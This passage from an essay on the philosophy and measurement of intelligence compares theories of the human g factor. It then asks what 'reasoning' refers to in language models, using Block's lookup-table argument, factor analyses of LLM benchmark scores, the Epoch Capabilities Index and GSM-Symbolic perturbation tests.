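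On this account the general factor is a result of development, and looking for its location in the brain is a mistake. Van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Borsboom drew this conclusion in their 2014 article "Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously". They argued that if mutualism is correct, an IQ score is an index, and psychologists should choose between indices mainly by how well each predicts what they want to know. They revived Boring's slogan but used it differently. Boring told critics that slow workers simply had less intelligence. Someone who regards IQ as an index can say only that slow workers score lower on this index, and must then explain why anyone should prefer it to one that gives less weight to speed.

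### Processes that many tests share

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway offered a third alternative in "Process Overlap Theory" (2016). Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because the tests share some components, but they also identify those components. Every test needs processes specific to its subject, such as knowing words or picturing shapes. Most tests also need some of the executive processes, which hold information in mind, keep attention on the task and suppress distractions. No single executive process is necessary for every test, but any two tests are likely to share at least one.

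They also propose that executive processes act as bottlenecks, so differences in these processes affect many scores at once. In a simplified version of their formula, a person solves an item only if both the executive part and the specific part of the work succeed, and the two probabilities multiply. Someone whose executive part succeeds half the time will solve at most half the items, however good she is with words or shapes. If her chances of success on the specific part are 0.9 for verbal items and 0.8 for spatial ones, she will solve 45 per cent and 40 per cent. Someone with the same specific skills and a 0.9 chance on the executive part will solve 81 and 72 per cent.

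Kovacs and Conway conclude that *g* is an index of these overlapping processes and not an ability in its own right. A critic could object that these processes are what "intelligence" refers to. The objection would be strong if the executive processes were always strong or weak together, since we could then treat them as one quantity for most purposes. But people can be better at holding information than at ignoring distractions. To the extent that these abilities vary separately, "intelligence" is somewhat like "hardness", which covers both resistance to scratches and resistance to dents.

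### Evidence that could separate the models

All four models can produce positive correlations and a general factor, so further tests of fit are unlikely to decide between them. Their predictions differ more clearly about what happens when something changes within a person.

| Model | Why the tests correlate | What a total score is | Effect of a change in one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | All use one general ability | A rough measurement of that ability | Every test changes if the component is the general ability |
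| Sampling | They share many small elements | An index of the elements | Only tests that use the element change |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | An index of the abilities | One ability changes first, and others may follow |
| Process overlap | They share some executive processes | An index, mostly of those processes | Many tests change if the process is executive, and few if it is specific |

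John Protzko and Roberto Colom used this approach in a 2021 review of how brain injuries affect test scores. They found that damage to a small area of the cortex lowers some abilities and leaves others intact, which counts against any model in which a loss in one ability must lower the rest. They thought the evidence best supported two sorts of model, one with a general ability alongside separate specific ones and the other a form of Thomson's. But if every test drew on a random half of the 1,000 elements, an injury that destroyed 20 of them would remove about 10 of the 500 behind each test, and every score would drop slightly. Thomson's model can explain large losses on some tests and none on others only if the tests draw on particular elements in particular places.

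Where the damage occurs also matters. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied 80 patients with brain injuries. They estimated how much of each injury lay in a network of regions that is active during many kinds of difficult task, and how much lay in regions specialised for language. Damage to the first network, but not to the language regions, predicted a loss in the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The pattern was reversed for fluency with words. This fits process overlap well, since it suggests that some parts of the brain contribute to many tasks, but not equally to all. A supporter of *g* could reply that the general ability lies in the first network.

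The evidence for mutualism is mixed. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. But Fernand Gobet and Giovanni Sala (2023) reviewed attempts to train abilities such as working memory and concluded that, in studies with proper comparison groups, the training does essentially nothing for abilities unlike the trained one. With the *c* of 0.2 in the example, raising one ability by 5 points and keeping it there should eventually raise the other by 1 point. Mutualists can reply that a few weeks of practice are too short for this, since their model concerns years of growth. The training results still count against any large or quick effect of one ability on another.

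Genetic research has provided the strongest recent evidence for general intelligence. Javier de la Fuente and colleagues (2021) analysed genetic data and scores on seven cognitive tests from a very large British health study. The genetic influences on the tests overlapped, and one general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variance, ranging from 9 per cent for one test to 95 per cent for another. This makes it unlikely that the correlations between test scores come only from schooling or test-taking habits. But a gene can affect many separate parts of the brain, and the 58 per cent figure reflects the combined effects of a great many genes. In Thomson's terms, genes might influence elements that different tests share. It is therefore unclear, as it was with *g*, whether the general genetic factor is a cause or a summary of many causes.

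Changes in scores across a whole population are evidence against a single quantity. Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon (2023) examined scores from almost 400,000 American adults who took a free online test. Scores for verbal reasoning, number and letter series, and patterns of shapes fell between 2006 and 2018, while scores for mentally rotating objects rose between 2011 and 2018. If only one quantity had changed, all the scores should have moved in the same direction. The people who volunteered may have differed from year to year, so this is not strong evidence about Americans in general, but it does show that two groups can differ on these tests in a way that a single quantity would not explain.

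### What kind of thing it might be

Philosophers have recently asked whether intelligence is a natural kind, as they did with tigers and water. In "What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?" (2018), Davide Serpico argues that the standard approach, which treats intelligence as one general and highly heritable ability, assumes that intelligence has an essence and does not match the divisions that cognitive science has found. He also considers whether intelligence is a property cluster kind, as Boyd defines it. Mutualism would supply the mechanism that such a kind needs. But Serpico doubts this account too, and concludes that intelligence may not be a kind in any traditional sense.

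His doubts seem reasonable. Biologists know what keeps a tiger's traits together, but psychologists disagree about which of several proposed mechanisms produces the correlations between abilities. The cluster may also result from how they choose tests. A test designer who wants a reliable total score will often drop tasks that correlate poorly with the rest, so the remaining tasks appear to cluster more tightly than people's abilities do.

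Devin Curry gives a more favourable account of *g* in "*g* as Bridge Model" (2021). He thinks *g* is a good model of the relation between what people ordinarily call intelligence and the mechanisms in the brain, because it picks out the part of everyday intelligence that depends on certain mechanisms, and the mechanisms that matter to that part, and ignores the rest. He accepts that it is a poor model of the brain mechanisms themselves, and also of everyday intelligence, since it leaves out much that people admire. Similarly, a diagram of ferry routes reliably shows which ports are connected, even though it is useless as a map of the towns or the sea bed.

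In "Street Smarts" (2021), Curry argues that being intelligent in the everyday sense means being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks worth solving. A sailor and a lawyer may then call different people intelligent without either being mistaken. In answer to Block's question, this suggests that people who define intelligence by IQ tests and people who do not are often talking about different but overlapping sets of abilities. Attributions of intelligence are still not a matter of opinion, because once the sailor has said that he means finding one's way at sea, he can be wrong about who is good at it.

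The evidence for a single quantity is therefore much weaker than it was for temperature. Psychologists choose and weight their tests partly so that they agree, and four different explanations of the agreement remain possible. There may be a common cause, and the genetic results give some support to that view. But for now a careful psychologist should treat IQ as an index of several abilities that go together in human beings, and expect it to predict less well among people with an unusual mix of them. Nearly all the evidence comes from one species, whose members have similar brains and often similar schooling, so it resembles the engineer's evidence in that respect too.

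Even if "intelligence" names no single quantity, an IQ test can still give a wrong result, just as the worn scale did for both of Newton's masses. If a girl forgets her glasses on the day of the test, her score will probably be too low, whether it is taken as a measurement of *g* or as an index of her separate abilities.

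## What "reasoning" could refer to in language models

Benchmarks for language models include many school arithmetic problems like this one:

*A gardener buys 4 trays of 12 seedlings. Frost kills 9 of them, and she plants the rest in 3 equal rows. How many seedlings are in each row?*

The answer is 13, because she starts with 48 seedlings, loses 9, and divides the other 39 among 3 rows. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe that companies usually report progress in "reasoning" as the share of such questions that a model answers correctly. But a system could reach 13 without working the problem through. It might have stored the problem with its answer, or it might follow an unsound rule, such as adding the number of trays to the number of seedlings in each tray and subtracting the number of rows, since 4 + 12 − 3 also gives 13. If the numbers in the problem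 were changed, the three methods would generally give different answers.

| Version of the problem | Working it through | Recalling the stored answer | The silly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 trays instead of 4 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Frost kills 12 instead of 9 | 12 | 13 | 13 |

An operational definition of reasoning as giving the right answer would have the same drawback as Boring's definition, because it would rule out a system reaching the right answer without reasoning. Under this definition, all three systems would count as reasoning about the original problem.

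### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's best-known argument about machines is directed against a more careful definition of this type. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), pointed out that anyone who defines intelligence as passing this test makes the test infallible. By "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason, not the quantity in which people differ. He improved the definition on the behaviourist's behalf, making intelligence the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. He then described a machine that has this capacity:

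1. There is a limit to how fast people type, so only a finite number of different conversations fit into an hour.
2. A huge team of programmers writes out every one in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on.

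The machine would solve the seedling problem and then discuss gardening, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had thought of every reply beforehand. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he called psychologism.

Nobody could build the machine. Block's own rough estimate was that it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a claim about what intelligence is must also hold in cases that are merely possible. For a narrow benchmark, though, the table is practical. If each of the four numbers in the seedling problem can be anything from 1 to 100, there are 100 million versions. At two bytes per answer, the table takes up 200 megabytes, which fits on a phone. It would get full marks on any test drawn from those versions but fail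 on a problem with 101 trays. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give 13 × 12.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that gives large tables scores close to zero. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each scores log₂ *m* / (*mb*), which for the seedling table is about 17 billionths. But a table with two one-bit entries scores 0.5, so the measure is better at penalising size than at detecting recall.

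Block aimed the argument partly at functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Some functionalists had defended it by arguing that inner differences don't matter to intelligence if they never affect what a system does or would do. The lookup table is a good answer to that defence, but functionalists don't need the defence. When a person works through the seedling problem, the thought that 39 seedlings survived results from the subtraction and leads to the division. The same thought would also supply the answer if somebody asked how many survived. In Block's machine, the replies to these two questions are separate entries. If a programmer had mistakenly written 38 survivors in one, the other would still give 13 in each row. Nothing in the machine plays the role of the thought about 39, so a functionalist can agree with Block that the machine isn't thinking,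 as long as she accepts that the right behaviour is not enough for thinking.

Functionalists and Block still disagree about other machines. Block imagined a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and he thought it would not be intelligent either. A functionalist has reason to doubt this, because a simulation that accurate would contain states that depend on one another much as your thoughts do.

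### Taking the word from human beings

If process matters, we need to know which process "reasoning" refers to. People applied the word to one another long before computers existed, so it may have got its referent from human samples, as "gold" did from pieces of metal. Block used Putnam's account in this way for "intelligent". In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but only because he copies each one's moves against the other. We stop calling Jones a genius when we find out, and Block denied that this changes the meaning of "intelligent".

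On this account, a model reasons if and only if its process has the same nature as the one people normally go through. The benchmark gives a wrong result when a system gets 13 from a stored answer or the silly rule. It also does so when a model goes through the human process but is marked wrong, perhaps because it writes 31 instead of 13, or because whoever wrote the answer key forgot the frost and put 16. If researchers found that models' answers came from a process without the feature that makes the human cases reasoning, then models would not reason, and no score, however high, would be evidence against that finding.

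Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe both kinds of error using an old distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while an anxious student may perform badly despite having it. They complain that researchers readily suspect models of performing well without competence but seldom consider that models may have a competence and perform badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that when people and models are compared, the people may get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither. But we need some idea of what the competence is before we can attribute a failure to performance alone.

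The qua problem arises again here because human reasoning has a nature at several levels. If the relevant nature includes neurons, we need no experiment to show that language models do not reason. Block rejected this sort of answer. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

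Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, conclude that the evidence does not yet support attributing human-like reasoning to models. Part of their case concerns how well models transfer their abilities to new problems, which is clearly relevant. They also mention critics who stress that people learn to think by handling things and taking part in shared practices, whereas a text-based model learns from the written traces of those practices. This is less clearly relevant, since it may describe how people learn to reason rather than what they do when they reason.

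Relying on human samples is also risky, because psychologists could discover something surprising about them. A critic asked Block what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He answered that, if the word "intelligent" is tied to whatever people do, he would have to call the machine intelligent. He compared the question to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. Block's answer is consistent, and he was surely right that people are not lookup tables. But the human samples may not all share one process, since many adults recall that 4 × 12 is 48, and some have met so many problems like the gardener's that they hardly think about the steps.

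### Naming whatever passes the benchmark

Engineers could instead introduce "reasoning" as a new term, without using human reasoning as an example. They would use a benchmark to pick out cases of it, as a touchstone is used to pick out gold, and the word would name whatever normally produces models' correct answers. A benchmark result would be wrong if a system passed for some other reason, or failed despite having what normally leads to success.

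On this view, if most correct answers to seedling problems came from stored copies, "reasoning" would name recall, and a model that multiplied, subtracted and divided would be passing for an abnormal reason. It would also be almost impossible to discover that models do not reason, because researchers would have to find that the successes had no common cause. But if engineers learned that the successes came from stored copies, most of them would surely say that the models had not been reasoning. They must therefore already have in mind a description of the cause that excludes recall, just as the description of phlogiston excluded oxygen.

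Many technical definitions avoid this problem by staying with the behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) writes a model's reasoning as

*T*, *A* = *M*(*x*, *C*),

where the model *M* receives a prompt *x* and a context *C* and produces intermediate text *T* and an answer *A*. A system that printed "4 + 12 − 3 = 13" would satisfy this formula. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) defines a capability as, roughly, a detailed specification of the behaviour that people expect of a model, and uses failure rates to show how far the model has it.

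*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a model's chance of success on a task to exceed a threshold, to exclude lucky guesses. If the threshold is 0.9, a system that picks a whole number from 1 to 20 at random doesn't have the capability, because it will give the correct answer, 13, only one time in twenty. The silly rule gives 13 every time, so it passes. The threshold therefore doesn't exclude success that depends on a lucky choice of question. Such definitions are good for an engineer who wants to know how often a product will fail, but they don't allow her to say that the benchmark, correctly run, gave the wrong result.

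### A kind with a role

A third possibility is that "reasoning" names a functional kind, whose members share a causal role but may differ in what fills it. Mousetraps are an example, since some use springs and others use glue. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* illustrates the idea with an AND gate, a computer part that gives a positive output only when both of its inputs are positive. One of his gates uses electrical switches. Another uses a cat on a leash and two caged mice, each of which can be let into the cat's view. The cat pulls hard enough to lift a gate only when it sees both mice, and lifting the gate lets a third mouse reach some cheese. Both devices are AND gates, though nobody could learn this by examining what they are made of. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisation" for cases where different materials can fill the same role. If reasoning is a functional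 kind, neurons and silicon chips could both do it.

A functional kind can still have a nature that people discover. Block mentions genes. Biologists studied their role in heredity before they knew that DNA played it. A word could get its reference from human samples and also apply to machines, provided that having the same nature means having the same role.

It is hard to say how much detail the role includes. Block describes two multiplying machines that always give the same answers but run different programs. One works in decimal, and the other converts the numbers to binary and back. In the seedling problem, a person might notice that each tray supplies 4 seedlings per row, which makes 16 per row, and that 9 deaths take 3 from each row. This also gives 13, and the reasoning is as good as the usual method. A role that required the intermediate result 39 would exclude it, but a role that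 required only the right answer would admit the lookup table.

Nwadike and colleagues offer a definition between these extremes. They treat reasoning as a search through a series of states,

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and so on,

which ends when a state meets a condition set by the problem *x*. Here the states might be 48, 39 and 13. What makes this a search, on their account, is that the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. They find a precedent in John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it searches for others to connect them, "and this is that which we call reasoning". They set reasoning apart from memorisation, which reproduces text nearly word for word, and from what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations. A model that has seen three problems like the gardener's may have to reason about the fourth.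 After ten thousand, it may be able to complete the next one as a familiar pattern.

The definition excludes the lookup table and the silly rule, but it may exclude too much. A pupil who has learned to multiply, then subtract, then divide for every problem of this type does not choose her steps or decide when to stop. She still gets from 48 to 39 to 13, and each number depends on the one before. Usage does not seem to me to settle whether she is reasoning, and "reasoning" may be vague at the edges, as "water" is. A less demanding role would require only that a system have states that represent intermediate quantities, and that later states depend on earlier ones in the way the problem requires.

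On that version, the benchmark is wrong when it passes a system without such states, or when a slip or a bad answer key leads it to fail a system that has them. If experimenters could find the state that stands for 39 survivors and change it to 36, a system that reasons in this sense should then answer 12. If they could find no such states in any model, or if changing them made no difference to the answer, models would fairly clearly not be reasoning, even if they printed flawless working.

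*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses a simpler sign of reasoning. It adopts the idea of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, that reasoning manipulates symbols to connect premises with conclusions. It concludes that a system that does this should give the same answer when only the surface of a problem changes, such as when a florist replaces the gardener. This check is useful, though a large enough lookup table could store both versions.

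### Three recent uses of the word

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that researchers should give up the word "reasoning". Most of the definitions he finds amount to thinking about something logically and systematically. But he thinks that in practice researchers now apply the word based on the format of a model's output. They found that models answer better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and then began to call the text of those steps reasoning.

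In his main argument, Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that uses a limited stretch of preceding text to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Engineers train the model to match its training text, but nothing in this process forces its outputs to obey logic. If a change of wording doesn't affect the logic of a problem, the probabilities should hardly change. Suppose a model gives 13 a probability of 0.95 when the problem mentions a gardener and 0.80 when it mentions a florist. The two sets of probabilities then differ by at least 0.15 on Højer's measure, and he would take this as a sign that the model has learned a regularity in its data rather than a rule of logic. He proposes the term "inference", which in machine learning usually means prediction.

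He is right that the definitions are loose. But the Markov description can't show that models don't reason, because it doesn't specify how the kernel produces its probabilities. An ordinary program that solved the seedling problem by exact arithmetic and printed the answer one symbol at a time would also be a Markov kernel, and so would the lookup table. People make mistakes in logic too, so the lack of a guarantee isn't decisive either, and the answer would depend on how the errors arise.

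Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) discuss abduction, which means inferring a likely cause from its effects, in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* If someone tells a model that 9 of 48 seedlings died overnight and asks why, it may well suggest frost. On their account, the model has used what it learned from many human explanations to produce a likely continuation of the text, without weighing frost against slugs or checking the weather. They conclude that models have a stochastic core, meaning one that works by probabilities, and only appear to perform abduction, though they accept that models often choose the best explanation from a list nearly as well as people do.

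Their point about checking is good, at least for a model with access only to text. Their emphasis on probability is less convincing. They say that a Bayesian network, a program that calculates the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms, is effectively inferring the best explanation, yet it also works by probabilities. The difference must be that its probabilities are about diseases and symptoms, while a language model's are about words. Whether a model's calculations about words also keep track of seedlings and frost is a question about its internal states, which we can't answer by looking at the training procedure.

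Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, thinks it should be uncontroversial that models reason, because he sets a modest standard. A system must regularly make reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects people reason about, in a way that goes beyond memorisation. In one example, GPT-4 predicts what will happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. He argues that there is not enough text in the world for models to have copied answers to everything people ask them. He adds that even a system that only copied would usually have to solve a hard problem to choose which text to copy.

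Rothschild is less of a behaviourist than he may appear, because his second requirement concerns how a system produces its answers. Like Block's psychologism, it excludes one kind of process without saying which others qualify. His conclusion is therefore compatible with much of what Floridi and colleagues say. A model might make good inferences on many subjects without copying, and still not do something that people do when they look for an explanation. The two papers disagree partly about models and partly about how much a system must do for the word "reasoning" to apply.

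### A loose label

Perhaps "reasoning" does not need a definite referent. A sceptic can say that it is a loose everyday word whose users never meant to name a hidden nature, so the causal account does not apply to it. As *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) stresses, the account applies only when speakers intend to refer to a particular thing or kind.

Everyday speech gives the sceptic a good deal of support. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, observes that it is natural to say that a security system is deliberating or that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. We use the same words for people, although what goes on in a person is very different. He calls psychological terms "permissive" and concludes that their ordinary use hides real divisions, comparing one such case to grouping jadeite with nephrite. Some followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein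 would go further. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature Machine* (2024) describes the view that psychological predicates are about patterns of behaviour and feeling, which we learn to recognise as we learn the language. On this view, no discovery about mechanisms could correct us as chemistry corrected Archimedes.

Technical usage is not much more uniform. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts as reasoning the rule-based handling of symbols, intuitive judgements that depend on biases, and predictions about how objects will move. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes visual, temporal and social reasoning, and notes that researchers often evaluate reasoning operationally. It is hard to see what single process could underlie all of these. They look more like a collection of tasks that people find difficult in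 similar ways. Disagreement about definitions does not prove that there is no common referent, as the disputes about heat showed. But Laplace and his opponents could put their thermometers in the same bath, whereas researchers who define reasoning differently often test different things.

The way we use "reasoned" counts against the sceptic. If a teacher learns that a pupil copied the answer 13 from her neighbour, he takes back his remark that she had reasoned it out, even though the answer is right. He must therefore have meant something about how she got it. The sceptic could reply that a word can exclude certain histories without naming a kind. We also take back the word "home-made" when we learn that a cake came from a shop, yet home-made cakes have no common nature beyond having been baked at home.

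I think this reply succeeds for the everyday word. If so, "models reason" can be true in one conversation and false in another, depending on which similarities to people matter there, and experiments on models will not settle the general question. But speakers can give a loose word a stricter use, as Almotahari does when he reserves "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge. Researchers who discount a correct answer after learning that the problem was in the model's training data seem to have done something similar with "reasoning". They treat the benchmark as fallible and try to correct it, and they would not be satisfied to learn that the model had used the silly rule. This looks like the drift that Putnam expected in words that begin with a single criterion.

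The functional reading best fits how these researchers use the word. It explains why they don't count stored answers and coincidences as reasoning, and it doesn't rule out a model for lacking neurons. But "reasoning" as they intend it could still fail to refer to any single kind of process. The states that take a model from 48 to 39 to 13 may have little in common with whatever produces its answers about frost or tilting tables. In that case, "reasoning" would be more like "hardness" than "temperature".

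## Evidence on whether "reasoning" picks out one thing in current models

Arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions about tilting tables all count as reasoning tasks, and models that do well on one often do well on the others. A single process may cause all these scores. Reasoning may instead be a property cluster, or a few mechanisms that each handle one family of tasks, or many narrow abilities, with a reasoning score only an index of them. These accounts make different predictions.

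| Account | Scores of many models | Changes to a problem that should not matter | Interfering with part of a model | Training on one sort of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One factor, even among models of similar size and date | Have little effect | Affects all reasoning tasks | Improves all of them |
| Property cluster | One large factor and some smaller ones | Have little effect on typical problems | Affects some tasks more than others | Improves others while the link between them lasts |
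| Several mechanisms | Groups of tasks that separate as models specialise | Affect some groups more than others | Affects one group and spares the rest | Improves its own group |
| Mere index | A pattern that depends on the choice of tests | Have effects that differ from task to task | Affects only a few narrow tasks | Improves little else |

The dispute about human intelligence showed that scores can share a common factor without having a common cause, so correlated scores are consistent with all four accounts. Studies that interfere with a model or retrain it can do more to distinguish the accounts, though most cover only a few models.

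### One large factor

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the differences in models' test scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found only one factor across 591 models and 12 tests. It accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in human samples. They declined to call it general intelligence, partly because their tests were rather alike. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to studies that did not meet the conditions for factor analysis, such as a broad enough range of tests.

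Later studies have mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Using a standard rule for counting factors, Zhu kept just one.

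Such percentages can mislead, because they depend on how many tests there are. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the largest component of their scores accounts for

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

of the variation. When *r* is 0.5, this comes to 60 per cent for five tests and 54 per cent for 12. A small set of moderately related tests will therefore appear to have a strong general factor.

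A more serious complication is that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so two unrelated skills will correlate if both have improved over the years. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that release date accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The shared trend alone would produce a correlation of about 0.58 between the two benchmarks (√0.47 × √0.72). Among the 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, and for 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the trend over time. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the largest factor's share of what the tests have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error was so wide that there may have been no drop.

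Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters in each model. He concluded that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. In his preferred analysis, which includes size, two large factors replace the dominant one and account for 41 and 36 per cent of the variation the tasks share. But that analysis also replaces a straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, and this change alone produced nearly the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, without any information about size.

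Even if the general factor matched model size perfectly, the scores could still have a common cause. Suppose that several thermometers stand in each of twenty pans of water over gas burners. The readings agree about which pans are hotter, mainly because some pans have received more gas. Among pans that had received equal amounts of gas, most of the agreement would disappear, although the thermometers would still be measuring temperature. Size could likewise improve one general process that raises every score. It could also improve many unrelated processes at once, because a larger model has more capacity for all of them.

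Shared training data makes the two possibilities harder to tell apart. Krakauer notes that companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and also try to raise their scores on known benchmarks. A company that adds mathematics textbooks and code to its data may improve two separate abilities together, and another company that buys the same data will improve the same two.

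The models are not independent cases either. Most of Kearns's 4,395 entries are further-trained versions of a much smaller number of published models. Testing a hundred versions of one model is more like testing one person a hundred times than testing a hundred people, because the versions share most of their training. Zhu checked for this by keeping one row for each underlying model, which left 89 of the 96 rows. The general factor's share of what the tests had in common rose to 90.2 per cent, so repeated models had not created the factor. But the remaining models are still not independent, since they have similar designs and data.

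### Whether the factor is reasoning

For "reasoning" to have its own referent, reasoning tasks must share something that tests of knowledge, coding and following instructions lack. Burnell and his colleagues' third factor is some evidence that they do, but Krakauer's results suggest otherwise. After he removed the trend over time, school arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with short programming tasks, and competition mathematics at 0.86 with the science questions. School arithmetic and the science questions correlated at only 0.47. Engineers use "reasoning" for both the seedling problem and a competition problem, but the two belong to different groups by these correlations.

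Krakauer supports the grouping with a less convincing further analysis. He subtracted the general factor from the scores and found mostly negative correlations among the remainders, averaging −0.24. He took this to mean that the general factor had been hiding specialised groups. But all five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so subtracting it leaves each model with remainders that add up to about zero. Their correlations then have to average about −0.25, whatever the tests measure. The groups were also unstable. The remainders for competition mathematics and the science questions correlated at 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024, but at only 0.13 among those from the next six months, though there were few models in either period.

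To look for further dimensions, Zhu tried to predict models' scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work, using their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. The average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement is small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted less well overall. The result is slight evidence against a single quantity. It does not distinguish a property cluster from several mechanisms, because both would give the benchmarks more than one dimension.

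### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. If a model has capability *C*, and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *α*, the model's expected score is

*σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent and passes through 50 when *C* equals *D*. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce the known scores. Suppose that a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. GPT-5, with an estimated capability of 2.65, should score about 93 per cent, and the older GPT-4o, at 1.77, about 28 per cent.

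Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula lets them compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, like Fahrenheit's. In its published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

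The existence of such a number isn't evidence of a single capability, because the formula assumes one from the start. Ho and colleagues write that this assumption is "of course not the case" and that they made it for simplicity. Suppose model A scores 80 per cent on a coding test and 50 on a vision test, while model B scores 50 and 80. If the tests are equally hard and have the same slope, the method will give both models the same capability and miss all four scores by about 15 points. The evidence therefore has to come from the formula's errors. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula fit well, explaining 81 per cent of the variation on average, but its errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

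Epoch AI later found the same tendency across more benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a second component, which separates models good at long tasks from models good at vision and mathematics. The size of this component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. If this component is real, a company can improve some abilities more than others, which is hard to explain if one process produces them all.

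Two results suggest that benchmarks measure something broader than a collection of narrow skills. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks of the same type have a median correlation of 0.79, and benchmarks of different types 0.68, which is not much lower. *Messier* (2026), which uses a different collection of tasks, ranks 74 models much as the Epoch index does, with a correlation of 0.84. If the index's ranking depended mainly on which benchmarks it includes, a different set of tasks should have changed the order more. But Epoch AI warns that sparse scores spread over many years inflate such correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

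People can use the number without deciding what causes it. A price index, for example, needs only a consistent summary of quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks what buyers pay for AI services as quality changes, using a similar fitted capability figure that it describes as an "aggregator of characteristics".

### Gardeners, florists and short seedlings

"GSM-Symbolic", a 2024 paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested 25 models on problems with changed details, such as a florist in place of a gardener. The researchers turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Many of the smaller models scored several points lower on the new versions, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95 per cent. Small differences are weak evidence of a real change, because the score of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time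 will typically vary by about 3 points from one set of 100 problems to another.

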